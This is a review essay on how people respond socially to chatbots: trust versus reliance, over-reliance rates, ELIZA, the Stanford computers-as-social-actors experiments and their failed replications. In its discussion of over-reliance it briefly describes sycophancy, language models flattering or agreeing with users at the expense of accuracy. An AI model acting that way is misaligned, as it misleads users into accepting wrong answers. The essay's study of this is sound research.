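# Human-like conversation in AI agents: cooperation, politeness, emotional responses and the risk of over-trust

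## Terms: social responses, trust, reliance and calibration

Chatbots are computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. Most current ones run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text how to produce a fitting reply. The replies read much like a person's, and many people treat chatbots as they would a person, saying please and thank you or confiding in them. Some people use companion chatbots, which are mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) note in *The User-In-Context Framework* that some users form romantic attachments to chatbots and grieve when the chatbots change or disappear, while others use them only as a tool.

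Researchers who study this behaviour mostly worry that it may lead people to trust AI more than its reliability warrants and that it may harm their wellbeing. One possible harm is emotional dependence, in which a person needs a chatbot to manage their feelings and suffers when it is unavailable or changed.

### One exchange, taken apart

A tenant asks a chatbot how much notice she has to give before moving out. The reply includes sympathy about the stress of moving, an answer of one month, and a question about where she is going next. She writes back that this is a relief, thanks the chatbot, and sends her landlord a month's notice without opening the lease.

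The sympathy and the closing question are human-like cues, features of a system that resemble a person, as a name or a warm tone would be. Thanking the chatbot is a social response, meaning behaviour towards a machine that follows a rule people normally apply to each other. This response is separate from her beliefs about the chatbot. She may believe that it has the facts about tenancy law. She may also believe that it feels sorry for her, which would be anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits such as feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Trust is her willingness to depend on the chatbot although she cannot fully check how it arrived at "one month". Reliance is acting on that answer, in this case by sending the letter.

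The distinction between trust and reliance owes much to Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machinery. They found that earlier writers had used "trust" to mean an expectation, an intention or an act. They sorted these uses with a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In their scheme, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The definition they describe as the most widely used, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, also makes trust relevant only where something can go wrong, but it is closer to an intention: a willingness to be vulnerable to another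 party whether or not one can monitor that party.

Chatbot users often can't see the evidence behind an answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined several hundred thousand chatbot answers in real conversations. Nearly a third (31.9%) invoked research, reports, experts or some other outside authority. Only 1.33% contained a web address that the user could open.

### How the parts come apart

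Clifford Nass and colleagues argue that people apply social rules to computers automatically, without believing that computers are people. This is the computers-are-social-actors thesis. Fabes and colleagues note that the social effects in the experiments behind it appeared even among users who denied that computers warranted such treatment. If the thesis is right, thanking a chatbot is very weak evidence of trusting it. For example, someone may thank a chatbot for explaining a lease and still read the lease to check.

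People can also trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See give the example of operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than the system would save. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites many studies in which people report trusting an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because the risk seems high.

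Reliance without much trust may be the more important case for chatbots. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) were openly sceptical of AI, citing invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they still relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts but avoided them, mostly for social reasons. The AI was available at any hour and nobody would see their mistakes, whereas asking an expert risked embarrassment. Everett and colleagues report something similar for moral advice. In one cross-cultural study, people said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones, but they changed their judgements about as much in response to either.

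### Calibrated trust

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Over-trust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Both can cause problems. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

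Lee and See add two refinements that matter for a general-purpose system. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function at a particular time or to the system as a whole. A chatbot may be excellent at rewording a letter to a landlord and poor at the law of the town where the landlord lives. A user who trusts it equally for both has low functional specificity, and will over-trust it on one task or distrust it on the other even if the average is about right. Calibrated trust therefore varies with how reliable the system is at each task.

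### Two error rates and a worked example

Trust is an attitude and reliability is a percentage, so nobody can simply subtract one from the other. Researchers therefore often count what people do. Over-reliance, the behavioural form of over-trust, is accepting output that is wrong. A single case shows little, since any imperfect adviser will sometimes mislead a sensible person. Over many cases there are two rates:

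- over-reliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers the AI gave
- under-reliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers the AI gave

In this invented example, an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts some answers and rejects the rest, then works out the rejected questions alone and gets 60% of them right. The AI's answers are the same in both columns, and only the style of its replies differs. The user rates their trust in the AI at 6 out of 10 with the plain style and 8 with the warm one.

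| | Plain style | Warm style |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 78 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 80% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 2.5% |
| Questions worked out alone | 16 | 6 |
| Final score | 76 + 9.6 = 85.6 | 78 + 3.6 = 81.6 |

Trust has gone up, but the score has gone down by four points because the user accepts ten extra answers in the warm condition. Only two of those answers are right, whereas the user would have got six of the ten questions right alone. A user who gets only 20% of such questions right alone would break even, and a weaker one would gain from the warm style. Accepting an answer helps when the AI is more likely than the user to be right on that question, which is a matter of calibration rather than overall trust.

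The total amount of reliance is a poor guide for the same reason. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an extreme example in which an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. Their final accuracy is 100% if they override exactly the wrong answers, but 33.3% if they override only right ones. The 100% figure assumes that overriding wrong advice always yields the right answer, which is true when there are only two options. With open questions, such as the tenant's, a user can reject a wrong answer and still settle on another wrong one.

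The invented numbers do not explain why warmth would make people accept more answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people mistake polished style for reliability. It also names sycophancy as a cause. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice, and the agreement discourages people from examining an answer critically.

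Both error rates varied with trust in a study of doctors. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) had doctors diagnose each case, see a simulated AI's diagnosis, give a final diagnosis, learn the correct one and then rate their trust in the AI. When a doctor and the AI initially disagreed, doctors accepted 26% of wrong AI diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct AI diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The groups were small, with 20 doctors per condition, and the correlation does not prove that trust caused these differences.

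### Why published rates are hard to compare

Srinivasan and Thomason counted only cases where the user and the AI initially disagreed, which changes the over-reliance rate. Suppose that in the plain condition above, the user had already reached the same answer on their own in five of the eight cases where they accepted the AI's wrong answer. That leaves 15 wrong answers on which the two initially disagreed, and the user switched to the AI's answer on three of them. Over-reliance is then 20% instead of 40%, although the user behaved the same way.

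Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three approaches to measuring reliance. Ten studies compared the user's final decision with the AI's advice, roughly as the two formulas do. Another ten tested whether people who disagreed with the AI were right to switch or keep their answer, since agreement may be coincidence. Two assessed whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed. Under the last approach, a user who replaces a wrong answer with the AI's right one shows "beneficial over-reliance", whereas the other two approaches count this as a success.

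Some measures depart further from the ordinary meaning of over-reliance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) counted over-reliance whenever a person and the AI both got a question wrong, so it could report a rate even for a control group that saw no AI suggestions. That group's rate was lower than the others', but it consists only of people's own mistakes. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams, over-reliance was 1.7% of the cases in which the humans had started with the correct answer, so the figure is not comparable with the 26% for doctors.

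### How researchers measure each part

Researchers usually measure beliefs and trust with questionnaires. Everett and colleagues list a dozen or so scales, many of which mix the two. One widely used scale asks people to rate both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" without separating them into subscales, so two people can get the same score even if one is impressed by the system's accuracy and the other by its apparent good character. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Someone may rate a system highly just because it agrees with them.

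In games played for money, people make choices with money at stake instead of giving opinions. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return, and the amount sent measures trust. Other games measure cooperation, including the machine penalty, which is how much less people cooperate with a partner they think is a machine than with one they think is human. Everett and colleagues see a problem with giving an AI the second player's role in the trust game, because an AI is unlikely to value money as people do. These games also provide little evidence about whether someone would believe an AI's answer to a factual question.

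Measures from advice-taking tasks come closest to the error rates above. Typically a person answers, sees the AI's advice and may then revise. The switch fraction is how often people who disagreed with the AI move to its answer. For numerical estimates, the weight of advice is how far a person moves towards the advice, as a share of the initial distance. Someone who guesses 100, is told 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5. The drawback is that these tasks are artificial. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and about a third simulated the AI. These tasks also need a first answer, which the tenant never wrote down. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the method breaks down in open conversation, where there may be no single moment of decision, an answer can be partly right, and the chatbot can influence how a user frames the problem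 before giving any advice.

Conversation records show how people use real chatbots, but only through what they type. A record of the tenant's chat would include her thanks but not the letter or the unopened lease. Biswas and Lin used a language model to label users' next messages in 489,283 pairs of answer and reply. Among the 368,644 pairs where the user was responding to something checkable, 28.7% of replies asked for support or disputed the answer. The rest count as "accepting", which means only that the user carried on without visible objection. The records don't include clicks on sources or searches elsewhere, and the count leaves out users who read an answer and leave. The study also did not establish which answers were correct.

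### Trust, or only reliance?

Some philosophers object to using the word "trust" for AI. Annette Baier, quoted in *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025), held that trusting people means relying on their good will towards us, not just on their dependable habits. The same paper gives a related argument that relying on someone means predicting that they will do something, while trusting them means judging that they ought to. On either view, a machine without motives or obligations can disappoint people but not betray them. Hardin, quoted in *Data over dialogue* (2025), would not trust a programmed automaton even if it existed to serve his interests, "although I might come to rely heavily on it". *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) adds the practical concern that talk of "trustworthy AI" encourages people to see AI as human-like.

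Other philosophers adapt theories of trust to AI, or treat trust in AI as different from trust in people; *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) describes both camps. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses "trust" in a deliberately broad sense but grants that the objection raises real ethical points. Much of the disagreement is about whether trust, by definition, involves good will. If it does, the tenant only relied on the chatbot, but if being willing to depend on something one cannot fully check is enough, she trusted it. The error rates are the same under either definition. The objection is stronger against questionnaires that ask whether a system has integrity.

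Everett and colleagues also distinguish what trust is from how people regard chatbots. They cite a preprint in which participants accepted "I trust the AI" as a normal, sensible sentence, but not the same sentence about the moon or a number. Those are easy contrasts, since people don't go to either for advice. A car's brakes would be a harder test of whether people mean more than reliance, because people say they trust their brakes without supposing that the brakes mean well.

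## The view that people treat talking machines socially by reflex

The worry about machines that sound like people began with ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. It held typed conversations mostly by rearranging the user's own words. Thirty years later, a group at Stanford ran a series of experiments to test the thesis that people treat computers as social actors.

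### ELIZA and its users

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described the program's workings in detail because he wanted it to stop seeming magical. ELIZA scanned each sentence for a keyword and applied a rule attached to it. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program matched "you" and "me", kept the words between them, and printed "What makes you think I hate you". Some keywords took priority over others. "Everybody" outranked "I" because Weizenbaum thought that a person who complains about everybody usually has somebody in mind, so the program printed a question about who that was. If a sentence had no keyword, ELIZA printed a filler such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

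ELIZA's best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist, since a therapist can plausibly act as if he knows nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumption. In Weizenbaum's account, they credited the program with background knowledge and insight that it didn't have. He thought an odd reply could even raise their opinion of the program, because they would think up a clever reason for it, but that they would lose faith in the program once they had to make too many excuses.

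He reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He also saw "a certain danger" that computers might create an illusion of sound judgement, since ELIZA had created an illusion of understanding with so little machinery. People were making more and more important decisions in response to computer output, and like ELIZA's users, they had to judge how far to believe it.

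Weizenbaum returned to the subject in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a set of lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, lists the reactions that had shocked him: people wanted to talk to ELIZA in private, therapists suggested automated therapy, and people believed the program had solved the problem of understanding language. An essay on Edge, a website about science and ideas, adds that many users became convinced that ELIZA was capable of empathy.

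These stories mix two kinds of reaction. A user who thinks a person is typing the replies has made a factual mistake, and learning the truth should correct it. Weizenbaum's secretary knew she was using a program, since she had watched him write it for months, but she still asked him to leave the room while she used it. Her reaction is more worrying but also ambiguous, because people want privacy when they write in a diary too, and that doesn't mean they take the diary for a person. Nobody counted how many users reacted as she did.

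### The Stanford experiments

Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues replaced the anecdotes with controlled comparisons. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass describe taking a finding about how people treat each other, replacing one of the people with a computer, and running the experiment again. They had done about 35 such studies by the time the book came out, some of them on television and pictures.

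The most famous experiment tests a rule of politeness: people give a kinder answer when someone asks "How am I doing?" than when a third party asks how that person is doing. Twenty-two people each worked alone at a computer with a black-and-white screen that displayed only text and buttons. The computer presented twenty facts about American life, gave a test, marked it, and displayed a message praising its own performance. Half of the people then rated the session on the same computer, while the other half answered the same questions on a second computer across the room. Those who used the same computer gave higher ratings on 20 of the 22 adjectives. Their ratings also varied less, as one would expect if many of them were giving the polite answer. In follow-up experiments, people were also less generous on a paper questionnaire, and giving the computer a voice did not increase the difference.

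Reeves and Nass chose people who used computers every day, many of whom wrote programs. When they heard afterwards what the experiment was about, all of them said confidently that they would never change an evaluation to be polite to a computer. Reeves and Nass do not think the participants were sparing the programmer's feelings. Nobody said they had considered the programmer, and the participants who used two computers assumed that one person had programmed both, so politeness to the programmer should have raised both sets of ratings.

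B. J. Fogg and Nass tested whether people return favours to computers. Participants first used a computer for a task, and it gave them either good or poor help. Then a computer asked them to help with a dull job, comparing colours to build a palette that suited human eyes. People did more of this work for the computer that had helped them than for a different one. In a later version, Japanese users also returned the favour to a second computer if it was the same brand as the first. Nass linked this to a more collectivist culture. If that is right, people were applying their own society's rule about returning favours, which a preference for a familiar machine would not explain.

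In an experiment on teams with 56 people, Nass, Fogg and Moon found that participants who believed they and the computer would succeed or fail together rated its information as better and friendlier, and changed their own answers more to match it. Sharing a colour and team name with the computer had no effect by itself. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of on-screen characters in online self-help programmes, gives the usual, broader summary that people think better of a computer that shares their team colour and cooperate with it more.

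Youngme Moon tested whether people confide in a computer that first gives information about itself. The computer interviewed participants on personal matters, such as what they felt most guilty about (a sample question given in *Mobile Health Interventions*, a paper on health apps). In one condition, each question followed a remark about the computer. For example, the question about the person's greatest disappointment came after a remark that people rarely used the computer to its full potential. People gave more intimate answers when such remarks came first.

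People also applied gender stereotypes to computers. *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* (Lombard and Xu, 2021) describes an experiment in which people thought a computer with a female voice knew more about love and relationships and one with a male voice knew more about technical subjects.

### Mindlessness and anthropomorphism

Reeves and Nass explain these results by evolution. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people were always right to treat it as one immediately. They write that modern media "engage old brains", so people treat a thing as human when in doubt.

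Nass and Moon (2000) called the psychological side of this mindlessness, a term they took from the psychologist Ellen Langer. A mindless person in this sense knows the facts, but a few cues in the situation call up a familiar script, and the person follows it without attending to the details that show it does not fit. In Langer's best-known experiment, people let a stranger cut in at a photocopier for the empty reason that he had to make copies, almost as readily as for a real reason, provided the favour was small, because the request sounded like one with a reason. Likewise, a computer that displays praise for itself and then a request for feedback calls up the script for someone who is fishing for a compliment.

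People can suppress such responses by thinking, as when a viewer at a frightening film remembers that it is only a film. According to Reeves and Nass, this takes effort, is always hard to keep up, and tends not to happen when people are tired or busy. They apply their claim to everyone, regardless of age or expertise: "All people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media." They also deny that anthropomorphism causes these responses. They define anthropomorphism as a mistaken belief that an object is human, and say such beliefs are rare.

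Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo (2007) use the word "anthropomorphism" more broadly, for something common and largely involuntary. Their theory has three factors. The first is that people know more about humans than about anything else, so human traits come to mind when they meet something unfamiliar that somewhat resembles a human. The other two are motives: people anthropomorphise more when they need to explain or predict what a thing will do, and when they lack company. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people who had become more aware of their own loneliness saw a vaguely humanoid robot as more human-like.

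The two accounts differ on who is at risk. If the response is a reflex that everyone shares, it affects the engineers who build chatbots as much as anyone else. Under the three-factor theory, the risk should be greatest for people who are lonely or have no other way to make sense of the system. Explaining how a chatbot works might then help, because users would have less need to guess by analogy with a person.

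The two views are compatible. Lombard and Xu distinguish mindless from mindful anthropomorphism, so a user can respond to a machine as if it were a person at one level and deny that it is one at another. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. Only users' behaviour can count against it, because the theory is supported whether they say the machine seems human or deny it.

### The argument from reflex to harm

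Nobody suffered because a few experienced computer users were nice to a tutoring program. To get from there to a danger takes several more steps:

1. People apply social rules to systems that show human-like cues, whether or not they believe that the system is a person.
2. Those rules include presuming that a fluent, attentive partner is competent, acts in good faith and cares.
3. Chatbots show the cues without the competence, good faith or care that would justify the presumption.
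4. So people come to over-trust chatbots, and some become attached to them.
5. People who over-trust a chatbot accept wrong answers and give away private information, and people who are attached to one may become emotionally dependent on it.

Weidinger and colleagues made this case about language models in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). They warned that people who see a conversational system as human-like may overestimate it, rely on it in unsafe ways and tell it things they would otherwise keep to themselves. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, some of whom worked on the earlier paper, later described in more detail how this could happen. They add that someone could use people's trust and attachment to manipulate them, but say the effects of human-like AI are often benign.

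The claim that chatbots show the cues without the qualities they usually indicate in people (premise 3) is the easiest to defend. Someone who talks fluently about tenancy law has usually spent time learning it, and someone who keeps asking how a friend is coping usually cares about the answer. A language model learns fluent and concerned wording from human text, and it can produce the same wording when its answer is wrong. Akbulut and colleagues point out that designers add some cues on purpose, such as a name, a voice or a typing indicator. Other cues are by-products of training on what people have written about their own feelings and experiences, so a company could make a human-like chatbot without intending to.

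Akbulut and colleagues base their discussion of trust and attachment partly on research about voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. People who hear an assistant speak with human-like fluency tend to think it more intelligent and competent, and are more likely to trust it with more tasks. People who feel affinity for their assistant are reluctant to replace it with an equally capable one. But social responses can also cause harm by making people less open. A human-like robot in a clinic can make patients ashamed, and they may then withhold important information.

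The politeness experiment gives surprisingly little support to the step from social rules to trust (premise 2). If the thesis is right, people gave their honest opinion in the lower rating on the other computer and inflated it for the computer that had taught them. People can inflate a rating out of politeness without thinking well of the performance. The team experiment is better evidence, because people there thought more highly of the computer's information and moved their answers towards it. The experiment with male and female voices is also better evidence, because a superficial cue changed what people thought a computer knew. However, the Stanford group did not test whether people accepted wrong suggestions.

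If the first premise holds in its strong form, a notice that says "you are talking to an AI" should do little to prevent these effects, since the Stanford participants knew they were using a computer. The value of such notices therefore depends largely on whether the reflex exists and how strong it is.

### Repeating the politeness experiment

The original samples were tiny. Journal reports of the politeness experiment list ten people per condition. With groups that small, a difference has to be nearly one standard deviation to be statistically significant. If the true effect is modest, the experiment can miss it, and any significant result will exaggerate it.

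Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (CASA stands for "computers are social actors"), repeated the experiment as closely as possible with 132 people in the Netherlands. The facts, the test and the computer's praise for itself followed the original scripts, and the program again displayed "this computer" instead of "I", as it had in the 1990s. The original participants rated the computer 5.6 on average when they answered on the same machine and 4.5 when they answered on a different one. Heyselaar's participants rated it 5.7 in both cases, and the variation in their answers did not differ between the groups. An experiment of this size could have missed a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as the original.

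Both of Heyselaar's groups gave about the same rating as the original polite group, which complicates the result. Heyselaar suggests that people may now assume all computers share data, so participants expected the first computer to have access to what they typed on the second and were polite on both. A paper questionnaire might have helped settle this, but Heyselaar left that condition out because a change of medium could affect ratings by itself. The matching ratings are weak evidence for this explanation, because Dutch students in 2022 may have liked the program more than Stanford students did in the 1990s.

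Robots should be a favourable case for the thesis, since they have bodies and faces. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one retest of the 1999 journal report and marks it as failed. In that retest, by Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), 107 students at a German military university chatted for a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled. They then rated the conversation and the robot aloud to Pepper, a different robot or a tablet. Pepper's average likability score was 3.05 out of 5 when Pepper asked, 2.78 when the other robot asked and 3.09 when the tablet did. None of the differences was significant.

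The chat was so short and harmless that participants may have had no bad opinion to conceal. The sample was also too small to detect an effect of the size usual in social psychology, which Leichtmann and Nitsch calculate would have required 222 people. Still, when a side question asked whether they had thought about "the human behind the machine", participants averaged 3.3 on a five-point scale. This counts against Reeves and Nass, because the explanation that the Stanford group had ruled out may apply to some people after all.

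Other groups tested other technologies. Hoffmann and colleagues used a life-sized animated character, and Carolus and colleagues used smartphones. Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula varied both the computer and the website to test whether people treat a website as a separate social actor. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means people were kinder when the thing they were rating also asked the questions.

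| Experiment | What people rated | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Desktop computer | 20 | More than 1 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Animated character | 63 | 0.66 for competence, against a questionnaire in the same room; nothing significant on three other scales |
| Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula | Computer and website | 72 | Nothing significant for the computer; 0.49 for the website |
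| Carolus and colleagues | Smartphone | 108 | About 0 against another phone; 0.57 against the participant's own phone |
| Leichtmann and Nitsch | Humanoid robot | 107 | 0.41 against another robot (not significant); −0.06 against a tablet |
| Heyselaar | Desktop computer | 132 | −0.03 |

No later experiment found an effect close to the original figure. The positive results are moderate and uncertain. The plausible range for the website effect, for example, runs from almost zero to almost a full standard deviation. Hoffmann and colleagues had several chances to find a significant difference and found one. Since journals are more likely to publish positive results, these findings could arise from a small real effect or from none.

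The website result suggests that people may direct their politeness at the software and not at the device it runs on. That would make sense now that people open a chatbot on a phone and a laptop and think of it as the same chatbot. It would also give another explanation for Heyselaar's null result, because moving to an identical computer with the same program might no longer feel like talking to somebody else. A fair test today would have one chatbot ask people what they think of it and a different chatbot ask what they think of the first.

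### Novelty or the strength of the cues

Heyselaar's own explanation is that people respond socially to technology that is new to them. In the early 1990s few people had the internet at home, and "extensive" computer experience meant email and word processing, so a computer that marked a test and commented on its own teaching was strange. Heyselaar points out that people have also responded socially to a talking navigation system in 2005, to Amazon's Alexa and to a lost robot that asked for directions in 2016, all of which were new at the time. The response fades as people get used to a technology. In a study that Heyselaar cites, people chatted with the same chatbot over three weeks, and their ratings of its likability and of their intimacy with it fell with each conversation.

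Novelty cannot be the full explanation. Robots were new to most of Leichtmann and Nitsch's 107 participants, only five of whom had taken part in a robot experiment before. Yet the group as a whole was no more polite when addressing Pepper directly. Researchers also risk deciding what was "novel" after seeing the results. Heyselaar classes a text chatbot in 2003 as familiar, though few people had spent much time with one by then.

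If novelty does explain the original result, the evolutionary explanation is hard to defend, because human brains have not changed since 1994 and Reeves and Nass said plainly that experience makes no difference.

Defenders of the thesis have mostly stopped claiming that people respond socially to any machine, and now say that the response depends on the machine's cues. Lombard and Xu class a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a human or animal shape as primary cues, any one of which should be enough to produce a social response. Size, movement, a mechanical voice and language itself are secondary cues, which may or may not produce one. Warm, informal language works better than cold, formal language. They also expect responses to vary with the person and the setting. On this view, a desktop computer that displays plain text provides only weak cues, so Heyselaar's result is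 not very surprising.

The revision fits Heyselaar's experiment better than it fits the others. Under the revision, the original computers should have produced a weak response because they displayed only text, but Reeves and Nass reported a strong one, and adding a voice did not increase it. Pepper had a humanoid shape, a face and gestures, but people still gave it no special treatment. In three studies with more than a thousand people each, Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger added pictures or voices to automated interviews and found a single, very small effect on how far people tried to present themselves well. Lombard and Xu also count revulsion at an almost human robot as a sign that people perceive it as a social being. They may be right, but if both affection and disgust count as confirmation of the theory, they need to state in advance which one to expect.

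Lombard and Xu hold that a machine that responds to what a person does can produce a social response without any other cue. This matters for chatbots because language models respond far more flexibly than a tutoring program that presented the same twenty facts to everyone. Fabes and colleagues point out that the classic experiments were mostly single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules, whereas current chatbots can remember a user and adapt to them, so neither the old findings nor the failed replications transfer directly. Akbulut and colleagues cite research by Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) suggesting that people adjust how sociable they are to each technology's cues instead of applying one set of human rules to all technologies.

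Some recent evidence comes from chatbots, although it concerns companies' customer service and not politeness. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) repeated, with some changes, a 2019 experiment on whether a personal, conversational style makes a company's chatbot seem more like a social presence. It still did, and people liked the brand more as a result. But the effects were generally smaller than in 2019, and the style had no significant overall effect on how warm the chatbot seemed. These results partly support both sides, since the cues still work but perhaps less well than they did.

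The two explanations lead to opposite forecasts. If novelty was the cause, social responses to chatbots should weaken as people get used to them, and so should the harms in the argument above. If the strength of the cues matters most, the responses should grow as chatbots get better voices, faces and memories, and experience with earlier versions will offer little protection.

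## Three opposing views: users discount machines, warmth helps, makers are the hazard

Critics dispute different steps in the argument that people's automatic social responses to chatbots lead to harm. Some think people know that a chatbot is a machine and treat it as less than a person. Others accept that people respond socially to chatbots but think this often does them good, especially if they have nobody else to talk to. A third group agrees that people trust chatbots because of their manner, and blames the companies that profit from that trust.

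### People know it is a machine

If users discount machines, the argument's first premise, that people apply the same social rules to anything with enough human-like cues, is wrong or at least too strong. The Stanford experiments left this possibility open because most compared one computer with another. People who were nicer to the computer that had taught them might have been nicer still to a human teacher. To find out, researchers have to give people the same task with a human partner and with a machine.

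Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, screened more than 11,000 records and pooled the results of 162 studies in which adults dealt one-to-one with a partner they took to be either a person or a machine. Both partners had to play the same role and perform equally well, so they differed only in identity and sometimes in voice or appearance. In some studies, a hidden person operated the machine. In others, a program played the human, or participants read about an encounter and imagined taking part.

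An earlier meta-analysis had averaged every kind of response into one measure of "social influence". Zhou and colleagues sorted the responses into 23 kinds and averaged each separately, using 468 comparisons from 146 of the studies. The table gives their main results in standard deviations (Hedges' g), where a negative number means less of the response with a machine. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

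| Response | Difference (95% interval) | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | −0.65 (−0.82 to −0.48) | 9 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilt | −0.38 (−0.48 to −0.27) | 8 |
| Seeing the partner as acting intentionally | −0.71 (−1.16 to −0.25) | 11 |
| Holding the partner responsible | −0.51 (−0.72 to −0.30) | 12 |
| Rating the partner as competent | −0.46 (−0.61 to −0.30) | 23 |
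| Rating the partner as likeable | −0.35 (−0.54 to −0.16) | 28 |
| Feeling that the partner is socially present | −0.28 (−0.52 to −0.05) | 9 |
| Trust, in ratings | −0.11 (−0.23 to 0.01) | 25 |
| Trust, in behaviour | −0.02 (−0.16 to 0.12) | 18 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 (−0.18 to 0.01) | 13 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.03 (−0.16 to 0.21) | 9 |
| Satisfaction with the interaction | 0.09 (−0.12 to 0.29) | 19 |

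People behaved much less prosocially with machines than with human partners. If responses follow a bell curve, about three-quarters of the people with a human partner behaved more generously than the average person with a machine. Results varied little between studies for both prosocial behaviour and moral engagement.

Zhou and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference and no difference, because failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. For trust shown in behaviour, the data were about 13 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. The ratio was about 11 for self-disclosure and 6.5 for satisfaction. For trust ratings it was under 3, so a small deficit is still possible.

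Some of these averages combine very different results. People were more satisfied with machines than with humans when competing against them (0.49) and about equally satisfied when cooperating with them (−0.08). The gap in likeability was −0.54 when the machine looked different from the human partner but only −0.06 when they looked alike, and the gap in competence shrank from −0.61 to −0.17. This weakens the case that people discount chatbots in particular, since a chatbot and a person typing look much the same on a screen.

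Participants who only imagined an encounter rated machines much lower for rapport, empathy and similar qualities (−0.71), whereas those who had a real-time encounter did not (0.08). Perhaps people discount machines more when they imagine them than when they interact with them. The Stanford participants were likewise sure they would never be polite to a computer. But only five studies used imagined encounters to measure these qualities. The gap was also widest in ratings of how committed a partner seemed to customers' needs, so the commercial setting may explain part of it.

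Research on customers has found similar results. In *Automated Versus Human Agents*, Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) combined 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms in marketing. They found that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but still value their performance.

### Less concern but equal trust

Zhou and colleagues conclude that people give machines as much instrumental value as they give humans, but less intrinsic value. People will work with a machine and confide in it, but they care less about what happens to it. The pooled results suggest that people apply the social rules for working with a partner to machines but relax the rules for treating a partner well, whereas Reeves and Nass expected social rules in general to carry over.

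Part of the drop in generosity may be sensible. Some of the studies used the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to share with another, who has no say. Everett and colleagues' point about AI and money applies here too, so someone who gives a machine less isn't necessarily callous. The drop in guilt is harder to explain this way, unless people feel guilty only when they think somebody can be hurt, which is also sensible.

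Feeling less moral concern for a machine does not protect the user, because generosity and guilt protect the partner, and users need caution to protect themselves. The tenant could close the chat mid-sentence without guilt and still send her landlord the wrong notice. Dismissing the danger of over-trust because people discount machines requires evidence that they also trust machines less, and the pooled results provide almost none.

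However, equal trust was not over-trust in these studies, because both partners performed equally well. Over-trust becomes likely when a machine talks like an expert but lacks an expert's knowledge, and Zhou and colleagues excluded such mismatches by design. Their results also fit a simple explanation in which people notice how well a partner performs and trust it accordingly, as they might with a satnav. If that is right, people's trust does not depend on presuming that a fluent partner is competent and well-meaning (premise 2). To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to keep a machine's performance fixed and change only its manner.

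The drop in moral concern might matter more for third parties. When an AI agent negotiates or takes bookings for someone, a person who feels little guilt about deceiving the agent may cheat the human it represents. Zhou and colleagues recommend that humans keep oversight of critical decisions in areas such as health care and education. They also worry that people who work alongside machines may get too much of the blame when something goes wrong, because others hold the machine less responsible.

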